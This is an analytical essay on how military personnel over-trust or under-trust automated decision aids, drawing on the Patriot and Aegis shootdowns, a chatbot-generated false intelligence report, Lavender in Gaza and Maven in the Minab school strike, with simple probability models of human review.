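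High stakes can make people either more or less willing to rely on an aid. Seeing that a strike would harm civilians made Israeli personnel warier of the aid than of human officers. Holbrook's participants were also deciding whether to kill, but they deferred to the robot. This may be because refusing a strike feels safe when the screen shows how many civilians it would harm, whereas both firing and holding fire feel dangerous when a robot identifies the target as an enemy. None of the studies tests this directly. It would help to know how officers respond when the aid advises against a strike that a human analyst recommends. Aversion to the aid would then lead to more strikes, as it did when the crew of USS *Vincennes* rejected the correct output of Aegis.

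The effect of time is harder to isolate. The more difficult aircraft rounds combined time limits with better-hidden features, so either could have caused the slight rise in switching. The Australian clips lasted about 20 seconds for everyone. Neither experiment can show whether an officer who rejects a doubtful proposal after a minute's thought would also reject it after ten seconds.

For these reasons, the experiments don't establish which error soldiers make more often. The Israeli personnel trusted human officers more, and the cadets resisted most wrong advice. Both results are evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will defer to any machine, but they are far from enough to show that underuse is the bigger problem.

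### From a dozen decisions to a campaign

Each participant made ten identifications in the aircraft surveys and 12 shooting decisions in the Australian experiment. In a campaign, an officer may review proposals every day for months. In the flight simulations of the early 1990s, people became worse at catching the software's misses after about 20 minutes of constant reliability. None of the new experiments reproduced those conditions, because the advice was wrong too often for participants to see a long run of correct output.

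An armed force therefore cannot forecast its officers' errors by multiplying the cadets' 8.3% error rate by the number of wrong proposals it expects from a targeting aid. The cadets received wrong advice in about half their trials, and officers who receive it once in 50 proposals might be much less alert. But officers might do better than the cadets if they learn the results of earlier strikes and come to recognise the aid's typical mistakes.

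An officer in a campaign also works within an organisation, whereas participants in these studies had no commander waiting for an answer and no queue of further targets. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures may instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who follows such procedures can approve bad strikes without any personal bias towards machines, so a test of that officer's attitudes would not reveal the cause.

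Officers who are reluctant to approve individual strikes may still approve many in total. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If officers approved every target that people proposed but were wary enough of the AI system to reject half of its proposals, they would still approve 100 of its targets in four days. Aversion to an aid in an experiment is therefore compatible with heavy reliance on it in war, and with disputed reports that officers in Gaza spent as little as 20 seconds on a target.

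## Patriot and Aegis: how armed forces come to over-trust or under-trust a system

An operator's habits with an aid come partly from the service, which writes the rules, sets the training and decides whom to blame. The US Army moved from caution about Patriot's automatic mode to near-total trust in it, and then to a ban on firing without permission. The main insider's account is *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and later led the Army's research into why Patriot crews had shot down friendly aircraft.

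### How automatic mode became normal

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone authorized Safeguard to start, its computer controlled most of the engagement. Patriot works much lower down, where friendly jets and airliners also fly, so the same logic had far more chances to misidentify what it was tracking.

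Hawley's early studies supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. The software was "brittle", meaning it was unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. Operators also had few points at which they could influence an engagement in this mode. When the Army first fielded Patriot in January 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used Patriot against Iraqi Scuds. Upgrades had given the system a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, but these engagements were too fast and complex for a person to control each step, so crews switched to automatic mode. According to Hawley, the Army came home "very full of itself" about Patriot, and complacency turned into unwarranted trust in the automatic mode.

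Critics soon disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit. But even a perfect record would have shown only that the system could intercept ballistic missiles. It would have revealed little about the false-positive rate, or how often Patriot would mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. That error killed people in 2003. The best evidence about it was anecdotal reports of close calls in which automatic mode had misclassified or misidentified tracks. Because no friendly aircraft had been lost, these reports were easy to dismiss, and the Army assumed the false-positive rate was acceptable with little evidence.

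The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training, although Hawley argues that automation often increases the skill operators need, because they have to understand the software well enough to know when to overrule it. In 1992 Hawley made this argument to the people developing the system and its training, and wrote a paper about it, but "got nowhere". Later operational tests produced some of the same kinds of incidents, and the Army still did not change its approach.

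Hawley's foresight should be treated with some caution because the 1992 paper was not published until 2005, two years after the shootdowns. Hawley recalls a senior warrant officer from the Army's investigating team saying that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003, but Hawley is the only source for that conversation. Hawley also concedes that specialists are much better at predicting what kinds of errors will occur than how many or when. The Army therefore had a warning with no probability, which may be why it was easy to ignore, though it was still a poor time to cut training.

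### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. According to Shukla's summary of the American and British inquiries in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026), the software of the Patriot battery guarding the base classified the second jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. Such a missile would have been heading for the battery, so the rules allowed the battery's crew to fire in self-defence. They fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

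A person probably approved this shot. Kahn and colleagues, comparing Patriot and Aegis, report that a person confirmed the wrong identification in some of the 2003 incidents. Patriot shot down only one other friendly aircraft in that war, and according to Hawley it fired automatically in that case.

The American board concluded that the Tornado's Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) equipment was probably not working. The British board also raised problems with the rules of engagement and with the criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile. Nobody expected such missiles in the area, so the crew had good reason to doubt the classification.

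Shukla argues that a deliberate pause might have let the software correct its classification, or let the crew compare the track with other information. But the battery lacked the communications equipment to see the wider air picture, so the crew had few ways to check the track. The crew's training did not encourage a pause either. Shukla quotes a Patriot platoon leader who complained that exercises had too much going on at once, so "all it trains you to do is just react".

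### The order to bring launchers to ready

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired again. They told batteries to leave the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Because the system was still in automatic mode, that change could be enough to fire a missile.

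Some days later, electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic-missile track on Patriot's radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

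The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. There was no ballistic missile, and it hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain what the interceptor had hit.

The commanders' safeguard failed because it depended on a step that had come to mean both getting ready and deciding to fire, and the director did not realise this. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and says the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. The board may have been right that there was enough evidence to abort, but a reprimand would not stop the next director from making the same mistake with the same settings.

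### When the permission takes longer than the missile

Patriot units operate under Air Force control, and after the second shootdown the Air Force barred crews from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each shot. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to work, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war, and its crews did not fire again. By luck, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, so the restriction did no visible harm.

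Whether it was an overreaction depends on what the Air Force could have known. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of which hit friendly aircraft. If the other nine were justified, a shot had about an 82% chance of being right. By the rule set out earlier, shooting then does less harm than holding fire unless a false engagement is more than 4.5 times as bad as a miss. Losing a jet with one or two people aboard seems very unlikely to be that much worse than letting a ballistic missile hit a crowded base.

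But with only 11 engagements, the true share of mistaken shots could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 52%. Iraq may also have been firing fewer missiles, which would have made the next alarm more likely to be false. A narrower ban that stopped crews from firing at supposed anti-radiation missiles but let them engage ballistic ones would have saved the Tornado but not the F/A-18, which was shot down because of a false ballistic-missile track.

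The Air Force still held the authority when Hawley wrote in 2017. By then the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, increased oversight of firing decisions, and taught trainees how to question a classification. But it had not made training much longer, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

### What Aegis displayed aboard USS *Vincennes*

The Navy relied more on its crews' judgement and taught them that parts of Aegis could fail. A 1991 training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues advised sailors to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not respond to IFF. If time was short, however, they had to assume that the contact was an enemy, even though they had learned to doubt the equipment.

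Human judgement had already failed on 3 July 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. Iraq's attack on USS *Stark* the year before had also shown the danger of holding fire.

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis worked correctly and identified a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, while the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards the ship. The Navy's 1988 investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports most of this. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian IFF code. But Aegis supplied the height, speed and IFF code without labelling the track an airliner, so the crew had to decide what the aircraft was.

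Some of the correct data was also hard to use. The combat centre's large screens did not show altitude, so people had to read it from a smaller display and work out whether it was rising or falling. One operator reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the recordings contain no such code from the airliner. The operator's equipment may still have been set to query the area around the airport and picked up a military aircraft there.

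The *Vincennes* crew therefore disregarded correct data, but they did not reject a correct assessment from the system. The case is also weak evidence that the Navy had taught its crews to distrust Aegis. The manual that Kahn and colleagues quote is from three years later, and a crew that trusted the system completely could still have misread an altitude. Stress and the expectation of an attack seem a better explanation than aversion to automation.

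### USS *Gettysburg*

In December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison, another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Both crew members of the first jet ejected and survived. The ship was in charge of air defence for the *Harry S. Truman* carrier group, which had just attacked Houthi positions in Yemen and then spent hours defending itself against drones and missiles.

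The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025. According to the press and Shukla, it found that several of the systems meant to help the crew identify friendly forces were unreliable.

| System | Purpose | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Queries an aircraft and receives a coded reply | About 11 failures a day in the week before; five failures and resets in the last five hours |
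| Link 16 | Shares positions and identities between ships and aircraft | Frequent dropouts; down for about three hours that evening |
| Cooperative Engagement Capability | Combines radar data from several ships and aircraft | Known faults when the ship deployed |
| Ship's main radar | Finds and tracks aircraft and missiles | Reduced coverage until shortly before the shots, while a helicopter landed |
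| Radar plane overhead | Extends the group's view | Problems with its radar |

The last two rows come from The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The article also reports that, because of IFF faults, the screen sometimes showed stale replies and sometimes did not show the most secure kind of reply.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed while the jets were returning, and that the new console operators were unaware of the IFF fault. They saw the jets as unknown contacts. According to Air Force Times, observers on the ship also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. By Shukla's timeline, the strike aircraft had landed, but defensive patrols and refuelling aircraft, including the two jets, were still in the air.

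A missing IFF reply is much weaker evidence of a missile when the equipment is faulty. Suppose that one in ten unidentified tracks is a missile and the rest are friendly aircraft, that missiles never reply, and that working equipment misses 1% of friendly replies. A track that does not reply is then 92% likely to be a missile. If a fault hides half of all friendly replies, the probability falls to 18%. A second track that does not reply adds little evidence, because the same fault could hide both replies. An operator who does not know about the fault has no reason to lower the estimate.

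This was an unusual kind of overuse, because the crew relied on what the equipment failed to show. *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The crew had other evidence that the first jet was friendly. It was flying at 300 knots, had descended to 2,000 feet and had already checked in with the carrier for landing. But a jet descending towards a carrier can look threatening to people who have spent the evening shooting at missiles and think no friendly aircraft are still in the air.

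Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that some of what the crew knew never reached their captain. He says that one operator received a friendly IFF reply from the jet before the ship reduced its radar coverage. Another, by his account, recognised the jet's radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. The article is an opinion piece from before the report's release, and Eyer names no sources for these claims. The Navy has since confirmed part of his wider argument, that the ship's software was at fault as well as its crew. An officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board", and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults.

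### Five minutes without an order to stop

*Gettysburg* detected the two tracks at 23:23 GMT on 21 December. By Shukla's timeline, the ship announced a minute later that it was engaging and fired its first missile, then fired at the second jet about 40 seconds after that. Air Force Times puts both launches about a minute later than Shukla does.

The carrier group used "command by negation", under which a subordinate acts unless a superior objects. Automatic mode works the same way, except that the system acts by default instead of a ship's captain. Command by negation saves time, but it works only if the superior is following events closely and can object within seconds. Shukla argues that the group should have tightened control once there were known faults in its IFF and data links. It could hardly do so, because *Gettysburg* had not reported its latest IFF failures and the group's staff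 did not know about them.

At 23:25 the group's legal officer noticed that a supposed missile now appeared as a friendly track. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Investigators found that the battle watch captain, the officer overseeing the fight for the group's staff, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The War Zone reports that others called for a ceasefire but people ignored or did not hear them. According to an aircrew account in The Aviationist's *Let’s Examine the Pilots’ Accounts Emerged After the Friendly Fire Incident* (2024), the carrier's captain ordered all ships to abort their missiles as soon as a landing officer raised the alarm. Both accounts may be true, since they concern different people.

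The five minutes probably did not affect what happened to either jet. To prevent the second launch, someone would have had to understand the mistake and get an order through in about 40 seconds. A prompt order mattered more for a third friendly jet, which *Gettysburg* tracked but did not fire at.

There were better chances to prevent the shootdown earlier. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the finding that people across the group had enough information and time to do so, but failed to give "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is about to make a mistake. Investigators also found that the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot, but they put most of the blame on the ship's captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent".

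### How institutions learn the wrong lesson

People in both services took a good record as proof that the next engagement would go well. The Army did this with Patriot's performance against Scuds. The Navy had certified *Gettysburg* for deployment, although the ship had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the rest of its group. One official told investigators that training had meant working through a list, with no time to try another method when one failed. Patriot's crews had also qualified by completing set drills. Qualifying this way shows that a crew can do the drills, but commanders treated it as evidence of how the crew would handle a surprise.

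Small failures also go unreported or uninvestigated. *Gettysburg*'s crew reset the IFF equipment five times in five hours without telling the group, although standing orders required working IFF. The Navy definition that Shukla quotes may have made it easier not to report the resets, because it counts a malfunction as a "casualty" only if the crew cannot correct it within 48 hours and it affects the ship's main task. A fault that goes away after each reset seems to fall outside that definition, however often it returns. Patriot's close calls in 1991 left no wreckage to investigate.

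Crews may hesitate to report a near miss if they expect nothing to come of it. After the *Gettysburg* shootdown, some aircrew members' accounts of it appeared on social media. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset that nobody was acting to prevent a repeat and that nobody seemed accountable. The Navy has since said it disciplined people, but it will not say whom or how.

Blaming one crew can also push the next towards the opposite error. After *Stark*, investigators faulted the crew for failing to defend itself, and about a year later the crew of *Vincennes* fired on an airliner. After the 2003 shootdowns, Patriot crews lost the right to fire. Shukla reports that the *Gettysburg* incident led to a sharp cut in flying and more restrictive air-defence procedures. None of this proves that one error caused the next, and some tightening was clearly justified, but a force that corrects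 only its latest mistake may overcorrect.

There is less evidence that career and command pressures distort judgement. Hawley says the "prevailing command climate" encouraged Patriot crews to trust the system, and that programme offices are too worried about schedules and budgets to redesign a system when late tests reveal problems. Eyer argues that the Navy has too few cruisers to hold back a ship that performs poorly, and that it prefers to blame one captain to avoid harder questions. Both are experienced observers, but neither measures these pressures. The Navy's report does not entirely fit Eyer's prediction, because the fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote in it that he had failed to assess the group's accumulated risk. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also lists poor cohesion and a lack of joint training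 among the causes.

### Can people supervise these systems reliably?

After long experience with Patriot, Hawley concluded that expecting people to reliably supervise a complex automated weapon is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation", because they are bad at watching a system for hours while nothing happens and then taking over within seconds. Hawley writes that the formal requirement for "positive human control" has had little effect because officials consider it met if there is a "warm body" at the console. A poorly trained crew can therefore meet the requirement without being a real check on the system.

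Kahn and colleagues are more hopeful. They agree that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident, but argue that training, procedures and staffing can reduce the risk, even though these measures are "not fail-safe". Their comparison of the two services does not show that the Navy's approach produced fewer errors. Showing that would require knowing how many friendly or civilian aircraft each service encountered, and how many it fired on, under comparable conditions. The two services have had only a few known disasters, and Patriot's crews faced more ballistic missiles, which leave less time for human judgement.

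The disagreement is partly about which moment matters. Hawley's argument is strongest once an automatic engagement has begun. While the interceptor was in flight, the tactical director in 2003 had to realise that a routine order had launched it, work out that the target was false and abort. It would be unwise to design a system that depends on someone doing this every time.

Preventing most of what went wrong aboard *Gettysburg* required no such feat. Someone could have reported the IFF failures, told the new watch about them or sent an air-defence officer to the briefing on the night's flights. Nobody from the air wing could recall one attending. A crew can complete these ordinary organisational tasks hours before any track appears. This supports Kahn and colleagues, though it also shows that a service with a tradition of human judgement can neglect such tasks.

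Hawley thinks armed forces should keep automated weapons, because a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm people who insist on controlling each engagement. Crews can also trust a system too little as well as too much. Hawley wants them to use hard cases to learn when a system deserves trust. Like Kahn and colleagues, he recommends the model of "high-reliability organisations", which keep accidents rare in dangerous work by staying alert to small signs of trouble. One of his examples is the flight deck of an aircraft carrier. *Truman*, however, lost two more F/A-18s on the same deployment. One rolled out of the hangar when the ship turned sharply, and the other went into the sea when a badly maintained arresting wire failed. Investigators linked the second loss to inadequate training, too few sailors and the pace of combat.

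Patriot's later tests suggest that better training has limits. Since the 2003 shootdowns, crews have practised similar situations, yet Hawley reports that such incidents still occur in operational tests, particularly when events depart from the script and operators face something they have never seen.

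## How false outputs pass human review in intelligence and targeting

An officer who approves an air strike usually does not see the target and relies on a file put together by other people and software. An analyst, a supervisor, a lawyer and a commander may all have to agree before anyone fires, but if they all read the same file, there are fewer than four independent chances to catch a mistake. Those chances shrink further when another file is due in a minute.

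### Three reviewers of one report

Suppose three people review every intelligence report, and each catches 70% of the wrong ones. If their mistakes are independent, a wrong report gets past all three with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. But if all three judge the same document, the errors that fool one reader may fool the others too. In the worst case, all three miss the same 30% of wrong reports, and the second and third reviewers catch nothing the first missed.

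Most real reviews probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 20% of wrong reports show no sign of the error, because the writer misread a source that the report doesn't reproduce, and each reader independently catches 87.5% of the rest. Each reader still catches 70% of all wrong reports, but 20.2% get past all three. A fourth reader lowers that only to 20.0%. If the fourth person instead checks the original sources, and catches 70% of errors of either kind, it falls to 6%.

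A commander who treats three reviewers' signatures as three independent checks will be overconfident if the reviewers miss the same errors. If 10% of reports are wrong, and each reviewer approves all the correct reports and 30% of the wrong ones, then 0.3% of the reports approved by all three are wrong when the reviewers err independently, and 3.2% are wrong when they all miss the same errors.

### The Chinese ship

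In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September, and Ynetnews describes CNN's reporting in detail.

An analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the report more closely and learned how the analyst had produced it. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". According to The Indian Express, more experienced analysts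 caught the mistake by checking the underlying information.

The second use of AI probably did as much damage as the first. Officers usually trust reports in the standard format because it normally means that a trained analyst has weighed the sources. In this case, software had put the report in that format, and nobody had weighed the sources. Anyone who approved a step towards the boarding because of that report was relying on the same judgement, so their approvals were not independent checks.

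Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, found the story all too believable. She told Keating in an interview for *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) that there had always been bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. AI makes it easier for them to feel confident while seeing less of the source.

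Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, although TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* points out that it is unclear whether the analyst knew of the error before the report circulated. The term fits the officers who prepared the boarding less well, because they apparently didn't know a chatbot was involved and trusted the report as a colleague's work. Training on the weaknesses of chatbots would have done little for them unless the report had disclosed that the analyst used one.

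Human review arguably succeeded in this episode, since someone checked the source in time, but it is hard to know how reassuring that is. A plan to board a Chinese ship is unusual enough to attract a second look, unlike the two-hundredth building on a target list. Boarding the ship would also have exposed the error, though only by putting armed Americans on a Chinese vessel, whereas a missile strike offers no such chance to discover the mistake before anyone dies. A CNN source said that other AI "hallucinations" had occurred, but people can only report the ones that somebody noticed.

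The evidence is limited because CNN's sources were anonymous, the Pentagon did not comment, and CNN could not establish what the cargo really was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

### A thousand proposals a day

Reviewers can also miss false outputs because they run out of time. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets a day. Twenty reviewers who each work one 12-hour shift have 14,400 minutes between them, or about 14 minutes per proposal. With four reviewers, that falls to less than three minutes. These figures assume only one person reviews each proposal and nobody takes a break.

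How many wrong proposals get through depends on how many the software makes and what share the reviewers catch:

| Share of wrong proposals caught | Wrong targets approved per day if 10% of proposals are wrong | If 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 2 |
| 70% | 30 | 6 |
| 50% | 50 | 10 |
| 20% | 80 | 16 |

If software makes a fifth as many errors but reviewers catch 20% of them instead of 90%, more errors get through, as with the improved air-defence aid described earlier.

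The catch rate can drop sharply as time runs short. Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes and catches 90% of errors, while a glance catches none. Twenty reviewers can properly check all of a day's 1,000 proposals, 100 of which are wrong, but four can check only 288. The result then depends more on what the force does with the other 712 than on how careful the reviewers are. If it strikes them anyway, about 74 wrong proposals get through. If it leaves them alone, only about three do, but it also gives up most of the day's correct targets.

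Commanders choose between automatic and semi-automatic mode when they decide how many files reviewers must handle, just as they do with missiles. A commander who requires 1,000 decisions a day from four reviewers has, in effect, chosen automatic mode for most of those decisions.

### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The best-known reports of rushed review come from Gaza. Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham, whose 2024 investigation revealed Lavender, that they had acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system early in the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that pace, one reviewer could approve 1,000 targets in about five and a half hours.

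If reviewers only confirmed that the target was male, more time would not have helped much. That check catches only the women whom the system has wrongly marked. If women made up 5% of the people wrongly marked, a reviewer would catch 5% of the errors, whether the check took 20 seconds or ten minutes. Catching the others would require reviewing different evidence, such as why the system had connected the person to an armed group.

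Officers reportedly used Lavender knowing that it was wrong in about 10% of cases. By Abraham's account, that figure came from a manual check of whether several hundred people Lavender had marked were affiliated with Hamas. Strikes could miss their intended targets more often than that, because a correctly identified person may have left the house before the bomb falls. For example, if the identification is right 90% of the time and the person is at home 80% of the time, 28% of strikes would miss their intended target. This doesn't count harm to anyone else in the building.

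The Israeli military rejects Abraham's account and calls Lavender only a database. It has said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists and that analysts must examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, since officers in a hurry may skip an examination that the rules require. Logs of how long officers spent on each target, and what they opened, would do much to settle the dispute.

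Less has come out about how officers review suggestions from the Gospel, which deals with buildings and other objects. But according to GreatReporter, the supply of targets rose from 50 a year to 100 a day, a 730-fold increase. If the number of reviewers had stayed the same, a reviewer who once had an hour per target would have been left with about five seconds.

But much of the harm in Gaza may have had little to do with officers deferring to software. Abraham's sources also said that in the first weeks commanders accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior fighter. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, a New York Times investigation from December 2024, described an order of 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians per strike. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had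 changed but said its forces had followed the law.

Such a threshold can allow far more deaths than Lavender's errors cause. Suppose that 100 strikes each kill the person Lavender marked and five bystanders, well below the reported limit. If 10% of the marks are wrong, the dead include ten wrongly marked people and 500 bystanders. According to one of Abraham's sources, commanders also influenced how many people Lavender marked, because they set the bar for counting someone as a Hamas operative.

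This may also help reconcile the reports from Gaza with the experiment in which Israeli personnel were warier of an aid than of human officers. Personal wariness has little effect if whoever gave the order has already accepted the errors.

### Maven in the Iran war

Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. At that scale, many people die even if the error rate is very low. If 99.9% of the strikes hit valid targets, 13 or 14 did not.

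The worst known error came on the first day, 28 February 2026, when two Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Most public information about the cause comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) includes their account.

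| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By 2017 | Walls and separate entrances divide the school from the neighbouring military base |
| 2018 | A satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings |
| 2019 | A US analyst records changes to the site in a system with no connection to the main targeting database |
| February 2026 | The site goes into Maven, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and becomes a recommended target for the first day |
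| 28 February 2026 | The missiles hit the school |

This is the same shared-source problem as on the Chinese ship, with a far worse outcome. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. Later reviewers who started from the database therefore had the same wrong label. The analyst's note was independent evidence that could have stopped them, but it was in a system that didn't feed the target list.

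Old satellite images do not fully explain the error. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the images used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The walls, the entrances and the football pitch were already there by then, so either the images were too poor to show them or nobody examined the images to check whether the site was still a naval base.

Maven did not cause the stale record. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes, and its replacement is years late. The Decoder reports that some of the target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, the programme the system grew out of, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting career field had declined during two decades of counterterrorism,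 so that by 2017 it was hard to find people to do the work.

### What part the AI played at Minab

The officials' most specific criticism is that some staff at Central Command, which ran the war, relied too much on Maven's AI. These staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why. Palantir replied in the Los Angeles Times that it is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for finding faults in that data, and that no evidence shows its software was to blame.

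If the officials are right, staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as reassurance when the system didn't check for the problem. Suppose that 1% of the records behind a target list are dangerously out of date. If an aid flags 90% of these, the chance that an unflagged target's record is out of date falls to about 0.1%. If the aid doesn't check for age at all, the chance stays at 1%. Among 1,000 unflagged targets, that means about one out-of-date record with the first aid and ten with the second.

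Few other safeguards remained. Maven had shortened much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was customary but not mandatory, and it's uncertain whether it would have caught the error. An optional procedure called target vetting checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but The Decoder says it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

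Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, disputes the officials' account. In October, he called Bloomberg's reporting "wrong" and said human error was the likely cause, according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*. The two accounts overlap, because expecting software to make a check that it doesn't make is a human error as well as overuse. They differ on whether that expectation existed and whether it mattered, which the investigation's records could presumably show.

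It also isn't clear what "recommended" meant in this case. Maven's AI may have picked out the site, ranked it highly or only displayed a target that people had chosen years before. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses that no available reporting shows an AI system deciding on its own to attack a school, and cites Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, as saying that humans keep the final authority. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports the same belief from David Petraeus, a retired general. A person very likely did make the final decision, but that reveals little about how carefully they reviewed the target.

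The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. US forces hit just over 1,000 targets that day. If both numbers are right and refer to the same targets, people accepted practically everything the model suggested. It seems at least as likely that two different figures were confused in the retelling.

The Pentagon had still not released its investigation in late November, according to Banner and Backbone's *Palantalk*, although officials had said in September that it had been nearly complete for months. Without waiting for it, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". That duty to verify is the same whether a person or a program proposed the target. Hindustan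 Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was part of the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks.

### Deference, accepted error and stale data

False outputs can pass human review because an operator defers to the aid, a commander accepts a known error rate, or an institution feeds the aid stale data. People often describe Gaza, Minab and the Chinese ship as cases of humans trusting AI too much, which groups these three failures together even though a remedy for one can be useless against another.

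Deference occurs when an operator approves a proposal despite having the time and evidence to see that it is wrong. The analyst who passed on the chatbot's finding may be an example. This is the failure studied in experiments on automation bias, and a more sceptical operator would help prevent it.

An officer who has 20 seconds to review each proposal and an order to keep up may approve false ones without deferring to the AI. If the commander knows that one proposal in ten is wrong and still sets that pace, the errors result from the commander's decision, and the officer's attitude to AI hardly matters. Scepticism training would make such an officer more uncomfortable but no better able to check the proposals. It is more useful to ask who accepted the 10% error rate, on what grounds, and whether they would have accepted it from human analysts.

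Stale data can mislead even a reviewer who distrusts the AI system. If an officer at Central Command had doubted Maven and looked up the Minab site in the official database, the officer would have found the same classification, because Maven's information came from there, and would have approved the target with more confidence. Only a source other than that database, such as a recent photograph, the 2019 note or a public map, could have revealed the error. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts now want automatic comparisons with services like Google Maps for this reason.

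Investigators can look for each failure separately. To measure deference, they can slip proposals known to be wrong into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Orders and staffing plans show what error rate a commander was prepared to accept. To check for stale data, they can compare a random sample of records with new images. At Minab, the published evidence for stale data is strong, the evidence for deference rests on anonymous officials, and nobody has shown that a commander knowingly accepted a particular error rate. But the order for an overwhelming assault did reduce the time for finalising targets, and someone also chose to cut the civilian-harm team.

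### More targets, all of them correct

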